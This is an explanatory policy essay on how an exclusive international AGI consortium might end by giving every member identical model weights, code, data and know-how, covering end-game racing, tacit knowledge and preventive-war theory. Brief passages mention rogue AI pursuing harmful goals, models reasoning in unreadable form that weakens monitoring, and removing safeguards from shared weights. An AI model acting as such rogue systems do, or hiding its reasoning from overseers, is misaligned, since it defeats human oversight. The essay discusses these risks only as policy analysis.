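# Giving every member the same models and know-how when an international AGI consortium ends

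## How an exclusive AGI consortium would end, and why members might race beforehand

An international AGI consortium is a proposed body whose member states agree that it alone may develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but it usually means a system that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Supporters want a single project mainly because rivals racing to AGI have little time to spend on safety, while a project without rivals could slow down or stop when something looked wrong. Several versions of the idea include a sunset, the date or event at which the exclusive right ends and members may develop advanced AI for themselves. One way to handle the sunset would be an equal endowment, in which every member receives identical copies of the consortium's final models and the know-how to run and improve them. Little has been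 written on this exact proposal, so most of the relevant evidence concerns similar arrangements.

A modern AI model is stored as a file of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model without anyone's permission.

During training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data and adjust its weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

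Inference means running the finished model. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a country with millions of users, or thousands of AI agents working at once, needs a great deal.

Compute is the chips used for training and inference, plus the power and buildings they need. The two tasks use much the same chips, so a data centre that a government builds for one can often do the other.

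### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an early and unusually strict version of an exclusive consortium. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure facility, the only one in the world allowed to train models above a compute limit, which they suggested setting at 10^24 FLOP. Its members would enforce a moratorium on such training everywhere else. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would verify one another's enforcement. Later they would track chips, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

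The proposal limits compute because chips are physical and easy to detect, and because every method of building AI needs them. Algorithms and data are much harder to monitor. The proposal acknowledges the weakness that, as algorithms improve, a smaller training run yields the same capability, so the limit would have to fall over time.

Inside MAGIC's facility, researchers would start with systems no more capable than existing ones, make those provably safe, and only then build anything stronger. Every member would share in the benefits, starting with scientific results, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. This is a small precedent for giving every member the same models and know-how, but it doesn't include the means of producing the results. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to vet its research before showing it to other researchers, including those of its own member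 states.

No such consortium exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, according to the US Treasury Secretary, the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But President Trump turned down global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

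### How little the proposals settle about the end

The MAGIC proposal has no end date. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds that MAGIC may build powerful AI once its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that they can do so safely. This condition does not cover when members may build it on their own.

The same gap appears in plans for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, until states can develop it safely. They add that the political will for this does not yet exist. One of their conditions for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, which would be something like a consortium. Someone would still have to plan how that consortium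 ends.

The most concrete clause on how a consortium would end is in the philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty, which appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The treaty is an interim arrangement that "definitive arrangements" must replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. MacAskill models it on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would need the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC limit.

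The draft gives no further detail on what those definitive arrangements should contain. They might prolong the monopoly, open development to everyone, or divide the assets in some way. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress, and the vagueness is presumably deliberate, since one of his aims is to avoid locking in major decisions. Two details would still affect how the consortium ends. First, if states dispute whether AGI has arrived, an expert committee decides, and its ruling would start a five-year period that members may badly want to begin early or late. Second, releasing a model's weights counts as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity that carries those votes, so no release could pass against its wishes. An equal endowment under these rules would therefore depend on American consent when the consortium ends.

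Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a different kind of agreement should end. Finke imagines that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute, and asks what should allow them to lift it. Finke first surveys eight treaties and treaty pairs on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely. They have either a fixed term or unlimited duration, and set out how a single state may leave. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals ran for fifteen years, with extensions of five. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, and the United States left it in 2002.

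Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement on four criteria: accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real level of risk), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when it has been met), how much sovereignty it leaves to members, and whether it has good precedent. A fixed time limit does well on verifiability and precedent but badly on accuracy, because the passage of time doesn't measure risk. A condition tied to progress in safety research tracks risk better but is harder to verify. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Any state could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

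Finke also warns that, if the agreement had a fixed end date, AI developers who felt confident it would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for a bigger effort afterwards. The parties might then have to widen the restrictions to cover preparation, which would make them harder to enforce. The warning concerns companies under a compute cap, but it applies fairly naturally to member states of a consortium. Their incentive to prepare may well be stronger, because states compete for military power as well as market share.

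### Why a known last day is a problem

That warning rests on a standard argument from game theory. Suppose two members belong to a consortium that will last exactly five years. Each year, each member either complies or secretly races. If both comply, each gains 2 that year, representing the value of a calmer world with safer AI. If both race, each gains 0. If only one races, it gains 3 and the other loses 1. The numbers are invented, but the steps below depend only on their order.

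In any single year, a member does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other races. The only deterrent is that a member that races loses the other's cooperation from the next year on. We can work out what members will do by starting from the final year and working backwards.

1. In year five there is no next year. Nobody can punish a cheat later, so both members race.
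2. In year four, both members can see that year five will go badly whatever they do now. Neither has any future cooperation left to withdraw, so the threat of withdrawing it is empty, and both race.
3. Year three now stands where year four stood, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to year two, then to year one.

Cooperation unravels from the last day back to the first, so each member earns 0 over the five years instead of the 10 it would have earned through steady compliance.

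Members can sustain cooperation if the end date is uncertain. Suppose that in any year the arrangement has a probability p of lasting another year. A member that keeps complying expects 2 + 2p + 2p² + ..., or 2/(1 − p). A member that cheats gets 3 once and nothing after that. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 2/(1 − p) is at least 3, which requires p to be at least one third. So cooperation can last even when members think the consortium will probably end within a year, provided that none of them knows the date. This creates a problem for drafting a sunset clause, because a fixed date is attractive for being indisputable, but that same certainty sets off the unravelling. MacAskill's clause falls between a fixed and an uncertain end, since nobody knows in advance when its five-year clock will start, but everyone will know the end date once the committee declares AGI.

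Cooperation between real states would probably not unravel all the way. Full unravelling requires every member to reason back from the last day to the first and to expect the others to do the same. In experiments, people playing games with a known last round commonly cooperate for a good part of the game and turn on each other towards the end. Relations between states also continue after a consortium ends, and a state that cheated could later lose trade or allies. Finke, who assumes that no signatory can switch off another's AI development, takes reputation to be the main thing that would hold great powers to an AI agreement, but points out that reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trade with states that lack it. It is uncertain whether they would, which makes reputation a weaker safeguard.

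More plausibly, members' compliance would weaken over a final period about as long as useful preparations take. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, is at least consistent with this. Its parties could not leave for around fourteen years and had to give two years' notice. Several violated its spirit or its terms before Japan gave notice.

A reward at the end can, in principle, restore the incentive to comply in every year. Suppose that the members agree to withhold a prize worth E from anyone they catch racing, and that they catch a cheat with probability q. In year five, complying now yields 2 + E and racing yields 3 + (1 − q)E, so members do at least as well by complying when qE is at least 1. If members can expect compliance in year five, they again have something to lose by racing in year four, and the same reasoning extends to the earlier years. An equal endowment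 could be that prize, since a state would surely put a very high value on models that all its rivals were about to receive. But it deters racing only if the other members are willing to refuse a copy to a cheat, including one with nuclear weapons and a large share of the world's chips. If every member receives its copy whatever it has done, E is added to both payoffs and cancels out.

### Three ways to race early

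Anticipatory racing is anything members do before the consortium ends, openly or in secret, to be ahead afterward. It takes at least three forms, which call for different countermeasures.

The most obvious way to race is to copy the consortium's work secretly. A member with scientists inside the project could have them bring home algorithms, data recipes or the weights themselves, and rebuild the work in a hidden national laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues designed much of MAGIC's security to prevent such leaks, with systems that have no internet connection, researchers who each see only part of the work, background checks, and non-disclosure agreements enforced by prison sentences. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to that project with the British mission,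 passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, and almost all of a consortium's scientists would be on loan from governments with their own interests.

Members could stockpile chips and staff without breaking any rule. The MAGIC plan withholds chips from non-members and from members who violate the agreement, but compliant members are free to buy them. In the Forethought draft, the right to buy frontier chips is one of the benefits of joining. A member could buy far more chips than it needs, run permitted models on them, and wait for the consortium to end. Scher and colleagues propose stricter monitoring. They would ban any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. This would show every member where the chips were, but it would not stop one member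 from owning ten times as many as another.

Skilled people are harder to count than chips. A government can build up its talent by paying for university places and hiring engineers into the narrow AI work that a consortium would still allow. MAGIC's non-compete clauses would limit this by barring its scientists from similar projects after they left. But if those clauses still applied after the sunset, they would also keep members from using the practical skill that makes the models useful, which an equal endowment is supposed to include.

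The third form is planning a fast start. A member can design its first large training run on paper, reserve the electricity, sign the construction contracts, and build data centres for inference that its engineers could switch to training as soon as the consortium ends. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the quickest planned build at the gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, would take twelve. A member that prepared could therefore gain roughly four months to a year over one that had not. Finke puts the current American lead over China at around seven months, so good planning alone might be enough to create or close a gap of that size.

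The end-game argument is needed only to explain the copying. Buying chips and drawing up plans are legal, so members have reason to do both from the day the treaty enters into force, however reliably they punish cheating. Even if the consortium had perfect security, members would still prepare openly and see each other doing it.

### The race before sunset and the race after it

Under the proposal, every member receives the same final model weights on the last day of the consortium's exclusive right, along with the same algorithms, code, data recipes and practical training needed to run and improve the models. Some of its reasoning comes from proposals for joint laboratories and for transparency between rivals. Its central claim is that members have little reason to race if they know they will all end up with the same models and know-how.

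That claim conflates two races, and one can happen without the other. The first, anticipatory racing, takes place before sunset. Members compete for a strong position on the first day after the consortium ends, partly in secret and while its rules still bind them. After sunset, they race openly, starting from whatever they hold at that point, to be the first to have the next, more capable system.

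An equal endowment directly affects the race after the consortium ends, because it fixes the models that everyone starts with. It can affect the race beforehand only if members believe, years in advance, that they will receive the complete package on time. If they do, they have much less reason to copy the models secretly, since they would be taking a risk to get what they were going to receive anyway, although early copies would still give them a head start on improving the models. Members with the same models would still differ in compute and the skill to use it, so a trusted promise of equal models could shift the early race from espionage to stockpiling chips.

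## What an equal endowment would consist of

A treaty clause promising every member the consortium's final models and know-how would need an inventory, because some of the things a consortium produces are much harder to copy well than others. The inventory could list six items: the weights, the algorithms and code, the training data and test environments, the safety tools, the practical skill of the staff, and the right to keep using all of it.

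### What the consortium could copy onto disks

The weights are the easiest part to hand over. If the final model had two trillion of them and each took up one byte, the file would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and every member could have an identical copy. Running the model is harder, because the chips must hold all of it in their fast memory at once. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of that memory, so holding the weights alone would take 25 chips. A member would probably want 32, or four standard servers, to leave room for users' requests, which most governments could afford.

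A member with the weights could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the member's own material, such as its laws or text in its language. This takes far less compute than training from scratch. Building a better successor requires the algorithms, code and data as well.

Algorithms are the methods for building and training a model, and code is the software that carries them out. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, distinguishes algorithmic progress that is easy to communicate from progress that isn't. A new architecture (the layout of a model's calculations) or a better optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights during training) may take only a few pages to describe, so a researcher could memorise it and take it home. Researchers at RAND also warn that such insights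 can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Progress spreads less easily when it consists of huge libraries of training environments, software designed together with the hardware it runs on, or algorithms that depend on a great deal of compute. A training environment is a task with an automatic way of scoring each attempt, such as a broken program and the tests that a correct repair must pass.

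This distinction is about what spreads on its own. An equal endowment would be a deliberate gift, which changes which items are hard to pass on. Nobody could memorise 100,000 training environments, but the consortium could copy the files. Software tuned to particular hardware would still cause trouble. If the consortium trained its models on Nvidia chips, a member whose data centres used Huawei's would have to rewrite the fastest parts of the code. A method that helps only on 100,000 chips would be useless to a member with 1,000, whose engineers could not check that they had got it working.

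The AI Futures Project has also guessed how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules. It expects about two thirds to leak if nearly all research were public but the weights and much of the training data stayed locked in data centres, about half if researchers worked inside a secure site but could come and go, and about a seventh if nobody could leave. The group calls these figures very rough and says it has no security expertise. If they are close, a consortium that handed over all its algorithms but kept its datasets could still be withholding about a third of its progress.

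Training data is bulky but manageable. The largest known datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read), or about 128 million books, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). As plain text, that would fill a few large hard drives. Legal rights to the data may be a bigger obstacle. Developers get some of it through licensing deals and from private suppliers, and a licence that lets one consortium train on a newspaper's archive would not necessarily let thirty governments do the same. The treaty's drafters would need to settle this when the consortium buys the data, because a supplier could charge a great deal for permission just before the consortium ends.

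The safety tools include tests for dangerous abilities, software that monitors what a model is doing, and records of past failures. They are easy to copy, but they are useful only to a member that wants to act on the results and has staff who can interpret them. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards out. Sharing the tools also carries risks. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, has to contain the right answers, so sharing the test shares those answers too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether joint safety research would advance AI capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm.

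Other safeguards are tied to particular data centres. Under Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. Those switches could not shut down a copy of the model running in a national data centre after the sunset, so members would have to agree to install new ones to keep this safeguard.

A member could hold every file and still lack the right to use it. Under the Forethought draft treaty, the organisation owns the intellectual property in its work, including the models, and hires one or more companies to do the development. An endowment clause would therefore have to grant each member permanent, irrevocable permission to run and modify the models and to train successors from them. The permission would also have to cover any code the contractors brought with them.

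### Skill that documents do not carry

Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes these definitions from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied the design of nuclear weapons. Their *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

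Much of the evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original Manhattan Project, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains the full study. When their chief designer named 70 people he wanted, officials asked why he needed so many, and in the end he needed many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The British bomb took five years, and its design differed from the one they had meant to copy.

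These comparisons probably overstate the importance of skill. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot tell how long design alone would have taken. They also note that three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a direct test, in which the Livermore laboratory in California gave three young physicists with no weapons experience only unclassified material and asked them for a credible design. They produced one, although they never had to build it.

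Michael Aaron Dennis probably gives the fairest reading in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, where he argues that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure but rarely stops it. American laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. But manufacturers gradually build skill into equipment. Laboratories once relied on a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by PCR, and now they buy a machine that does it.

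Nvidia published Megatron, a code library for training large language models. A Brown University student who had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 said that a high-school student could do it with this code and enough money. Meta and AI21 Labs later used the library to build models about as large as GPT-3.

The analogy with the bomb is also weaker for AI because Fuchs handed over a description, whereas a consortium would hand over the working product. A member would need only modest skill to run it, but a member that could not improve it would soon fall behind. RAND estimates that better algorithms roughly triple what the same chips can do each year. If that rate continued, a member that received the consortium's methods and never improved on them would, after three years, get about one twenty-seventh as much from each chip as a rival that kept up.

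The final models might supply some of the missing skill themselves. If they could do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can, they could do the work of their own engineers, and a member could ask them to plan and run its next training programme. Tacit knowledge would then matter much less than it did for nuclear weapons, and the number of copies a member could afford to run would matter more. If the models fell short of that, members would still depend on experienced people.

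That experience has to come from working inside the consortium. A member could send staff to work in every department for some years before the sunset, to learn how to plan a large training run and recognise one that is going wrong. But this conflicts with the security rules in the MAGIC plan, under which each researcher would see only part of the work. A country with twenty scientists there might end up like the British team, with good knowledge of some steps and none of others. Skilled people can also leave. Dennis, Manning and colleagues note that in 2022 reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there. A member could therefore get its full share of training places but have few of the trainees at home a few years later.

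### Three meanings of "equal"

Most literally, an equal endowment means that every member receives the same files. Officials could check this in an afternoon by computing a short digital fingerprint of each copy and comparing the results. This would prove that the copies were identical, but not that the consortium had included everything.

"Equal" could also mean equal usable capability, so that each member could get the same amount of work out of the models. Or it could mean shares in proportion to something, such as what each member had paid in or how many people it had.

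Two invented members illustrate the difference. Country A has 10 million people and 320 H100 chips. Country B has 300 million people and 320,000 chips. Both receive the two-trillion-weight model described above, which needs 32 chips per copy, so A can run ten copies and B can run ten thousand. If both then want to train a successor with 10^27 FLOP, the size above which the Forethought draft would require the organisation's approval, the run would take B about three months and A about 250 years, assuming an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training.

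If equality means identical files, this endowment is equal. Equal usable capability would require about 160,000 chips in each country, so B would have to give up half of its chips. Dividing the chips by population would give A about 10,300, 32 times what it has. Dividing them by contribution might change nothing, because if A had contributed a thousandth as much as B, it would be entitled to exactly the 320 chips it already has.

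Proportional shares suit things that members can divide, such as money, votes or time on a shared data centre, but not the model files, since half a set of weights is useless. The Forethought plan allots votes and profits by investment but reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries that keep to the rules, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. If all 193 members of the United Nations qualified, India would get about 0.9 percent of the total from this reserve and Iceland about 0.026 percent. India's share would be 35 times as large, but Iceland would receive about a hundred times as much per person. Dennis and colleagues leave open which rule is fair and raise the possibility that the least developed states should get more, or get it sooner.

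Identical files are the only equality a consortium could deliver in a single day. Equal capability would mean moving chips, power plants and engineers, and a member with most of the chips is unlikely to agree to that. The consortium could cheaply narrow the gap by also giving every member smaller models trained to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses distillation, more efficient use of chips, and talent as ways AI companies can keep up with rivals that have ten times their compute. With a model one eighth the size, A could run 80 copies instead of ten, although each would be less capable.

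B could also guarantee A some running time in its data centres. Providers can adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needs change, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage. For A, this would be the main drawback, because B could switch off most of A's AI in a dispute.

### Interface access, profit shares and public release

Some other ways of sharing the benefits of AI would suit country A better. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. An equal endowment combines the first two but leaves out compute, the most expensive resource. Dennis and colleagues also warn that one resource is worth little without the others, which is A's problem because the endowment would give it no compute.

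| Arrangement | What the member holds | Needs its own chips? | Can it build a successor? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal endowment | Weights, code, data and trained staff | Yes | Yes, with enough compute | Nobody, once the copies arrive |
| Interface access | An account | No | No | The provider |
| Profit share | Money | No | Only by buying the means | Whoever pays |
| Public release of weights | Weights, often without the data or training code | Yes | In part | Nobody |

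With interface access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. A could serve its whole population this way without building anything, if the price were low and its connections reliable. In everyday use, it might well get more from a generous account than from the model's files. But the provider would decide who may use the model and what it refuses to do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that companies also limit interface access to stop customers from imitating their models. The paper proposes an international body that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. The Forethought plan treats interface access as the lesser benefit, offering a cheap, restricted form of it to states that stay outside the project but follow its rules.

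Public release would give every member the same weights, but non-members, companies and criminal groups could download them too. An endowment would go only to members, and the treaty could attach conditions. It would also include the know-how needed to repeat the training, which developers who publish their weights rarely share in full. If one member's copy leaked, however, the weights would be about as public as if the consortium had released them.

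A share of the profits is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend money on chips, schools or anything else. One aim of profit-sharing, according to *Democratising AI* (2023), is to avoid widening the gap between nations that lead in AI and those that lag. But an equal endowment at the sunset would destroy much of the profit. While the consortium is the only seller of the most advanced AI, it can charge far more than its running costs. Once thirty members hold the same model and can sell access to it, competition would push the price down towards the cost of chips and electricity. Countries that had invested in the consortium for its profits would lose most of that income when the copies went out, so they would have a reason to vote for a later sunset or a smaller package.

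## The case for giving every member the same

The case for an equal endowment is that a state can give away a copy of an AI model and still have the model, whereas giving away oil leaves it with less. Making the copy also costs almost nothing. If the leader in a race can bring the others level at any time, and gives up only its lead by doing so, then a promise to share everything at the end should reassure rivals who fear falling behind.

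### A leader that can share at no cost

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply this reasoning to the two countries most likely to race. They argue that whichever country came second could face annihilation in a war against an opponent whose AI gave it military dominance. Both would be better off getting such AI at the same time, because neither could then dominate the other and today's balance of power would survive.

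Nuclear rivals have often sought safety by agreeing to limit their weapons. Under the New START treaty, for example, the United States and Russia agreed to halve their strategic missile launchers. Goldstein and Salib think this approach would fail for AI. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or schools, but a state that stops building advanced AI gives up new medicines and economic growth as well as weapons, because the same model can help produce all three. Sharing the technology would remove the danger of domination and keep the benefits.

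The simplest way to share would be for each country to promise the other its best models. Goldstein and Salib reject this because either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one. Instead, they propose a joint laboratory that would be the best in the world. It would combine a leading American company with a leading Chinese one (their example is OpenAI and DeepSeek), hire the top researchers from both countries, and receive both governments' AI investment. Each country would get its own version of the same base model, adjusted to its politics, and the two would split the compute for running it roughly equally. As long as no other laboratory overtook this one, each government would know its model was at the frontier.

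An exclusive consortium could stay ahead more easily than a joint laboratory, because its members would forbid everyone else from competing. But the joint laboratory has no closing date and would keep the two countries level month after month. An equal endowment would make members level only once, on the day the consortium's exclusive right ended. Goldstein and Salib's argument therefore supports the endowment up to that day and is much weaker afterwards.

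Giving every member the same also appeals to some members more than others. In a companion essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. If both runners are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race. But a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with ten miles to go, may be right to run. Similarly, a member that felt sure of winning an open race would need some other reason to give its rivals the same models.

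### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

One reason to give every member the same is that a state with a large lead may provoke a war. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country falling behind in a race has a strong incentive to attack the leader, since that may be its last chance to prevent permanent military inferiority. Even expecting a rival to leap ahead could be enough, if a government decided it would rather fight now than later.

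The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states might rationally fight. War destroys things the two sides could have divided between them, so there is always some peaceful deal both would prefer. Fearon argues that states sometimes miss it because of a commitment problem, in which one side will have a reason to break the deal later and no higher authority can make it comply.

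An example with invented numbers illustrates his model of preventive war. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 90 percent as much as the year before, so the whole stream is worth 10. Today each state has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 2. Next year, A will acquire a technology that raises its chance of winning to 90 percent.

1. If B attacks today, it expects half of 10, minus the cost of 2, which leaves 3.
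2. If B waits, a war would give it only a tenth of 10, minus 2, which is −1. It would rather accept nothing than fight, so A can take everything from next year on.
3. The most that A can offer B for waiting is everything in the first year, which is worth 1. B therefore does better by attacking.

A permanent split that gave 60 percent to A and 40 percent to B would be worth 6 to A and 4 to B, while war is worth 3 to each. Both would prefer that deal to war, but A would have no reason to honour it once it had the technology, and B can see this in advance.

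B has a motive to attack even if it is certain that A will never attack. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise after Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it produced the war by itself.

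Fearon also argues that if states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, a rising state may gain by giving some of its new strength away, because it avoids an attack. This is the theoretical basis for an equal endowment. He sees it in the old European practice of compensation, by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example, if A shares its technology and B's chance of winning stays at one half, B can demand 0.3 a year, which is worth 3 in total, so B gains nothing by attacking. Imperfect sharing can also be enough. With these numbers, A could keep the peace through concessions in the first year as long as its own chance of winning rose no higher than about 58 percent.

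AI suits Fearon's remedy unusually well, at least for the part of military power that depends on the quality of the models. A consortium could copy its model weights in an afternoon, whereas provinces and armies are hard to transfer. Identical copies might also reduce another cause of war in his account, the misjudgments states make about each other's strength because each hides what it has. On the day of the transfer, every member would know exactly what the others' models could do.

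According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, the commitment problem would be especially severe for superintelligence. The essay gives a more than 50 percent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country with that advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed, because no group of other states could punish it.

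It is uncertain whether any state would start a war over this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The first reason for doubt would be weaker inside a consortium, because governments that had joined one to control the most advanced AI would presumably take the technology seriously.

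*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies how monitoring devices built into AI chips could support treaties. It lists shared access to leading models and a single international project among the ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie warn that other destabilising shifts in power could still occur even if AI capabilities were fully equal. They also expect a leading state to resist, because it would much prefer to keep its lead and promise that its AI will never threaten other states' sovereignty, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

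A lagging state has good reason to reject that offer. Nobody can yet list the weapons that a more advanced AI might invent, and by the time those weapons appeared, the lagging state would have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that lagging states may push for equality early, while they still have military and economic leverage. This is a reason to write the endowment into the consortium's founding treaty, since members know least at that point about who would win an open race.

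### Sharing research as it happens

The AI Futures Project makes a related argument about companies in *AI 2040*, which presents a strategy called Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Companies would keep training models in those data centres, under a shared and gradually rising limit on how capable the models could be. The project gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

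Plan A would make companies publish almost all of their research, including algorithms and experimental results, though the weights would stay locked in the data centres. The project argues that this would remove much of the incentive to race. A leading company's main advantage is better algorithms. If everyone can see a new algorithm as soon as a company finds it, the company gains very little by finding it first.

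The project's own example is research into models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think losing readable reasoning would be a shame, because it helps them notice when a model is misbehaving. Each company still has a reason to explore unreadable reasoning, in case a competitor gets there first. If all research were published, every company would see any serious attempt by another, and a company that tried it would give up some safety for an advantage that its competitors would immediately share. If only government auditors could see the research, companies would again have a reason to try.

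An equal endowment would reproduce only part of this, because it would share the consortium's discoveries, whereas Plan A would expose everyone's. A member that found a better algorithm in a hidden national laboratory would receive the consortium's methods at the sunset without having to share its own. After the sunset, new discoveries would be private again unless the treaty required members to keep publishing. Plan A's logic therefore best supports an equal endowment when the consortium does nearly all the important research and members can detect work done elsewhere.

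Whoever was ahead would also lose a lot by sharing algorithms. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, supports full transparency but concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property. It would also require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Astral Codex Ten observes that China, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

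The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants several countries to hold equally powerful AI for a different reason: to defend humanity against rogue AI. These are systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of laboratories in many democracies that would build AI for this defence. The laboratories would share their progress with one another but hide much of it from everyone else, because criminals or a rogue AI could use published defences to plan attacks. They would be independent nonprofits with mostly public funding, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

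Bengio values equality mainly as insurance. If one of the democracies fell, or if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the other countries would have comparably powerful AI with which to resist. A single consortium cannot offer this insurance while it lasts, because it puts the most advanced systems in one place. Giving every member the same models and know-how when the consortium ends would provide it.

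But unlike a consortium of rivals, Bengio's network would include only democracies, and its laboratories would be independent of any government, because he worries that national interests would start an arms race between them. An endowment would give the models to governments. His proposal therefore supports the claim that several holders are safer than one, but it doesn't show that rival governments would stay calm once each had a copy.

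### What the promise does to a secret programme

The case for equal sharing is clearest before the consortium ends, when a member must decide whether to race it with a secret programme of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that the programme would cost 10 and have a 30 percent chance of matching the consortium's models, which would be worth 100 to the member. If the consortium will not share its models, the member gains 20 on average from the programme (30 percent of 100, minus 10) and so has a reason to cheat.

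Now suppose that every member will receive the models anyway. Matching them adds nothing, so the programme benefits the member only if it surpasses the consortium. If the chance of that is 5 percent, and surpassing the consortium is worth a further 100, the programme brings in 5 on average. It costs 10, so the member loses 5 on average by cheating.

The result depends on the numbers, and fairly small changes can reverse it:

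| Situation | Average gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endowment | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Endowment, with a 5 percent chance of surpassing the consortium | 5 | 10 | −5 |
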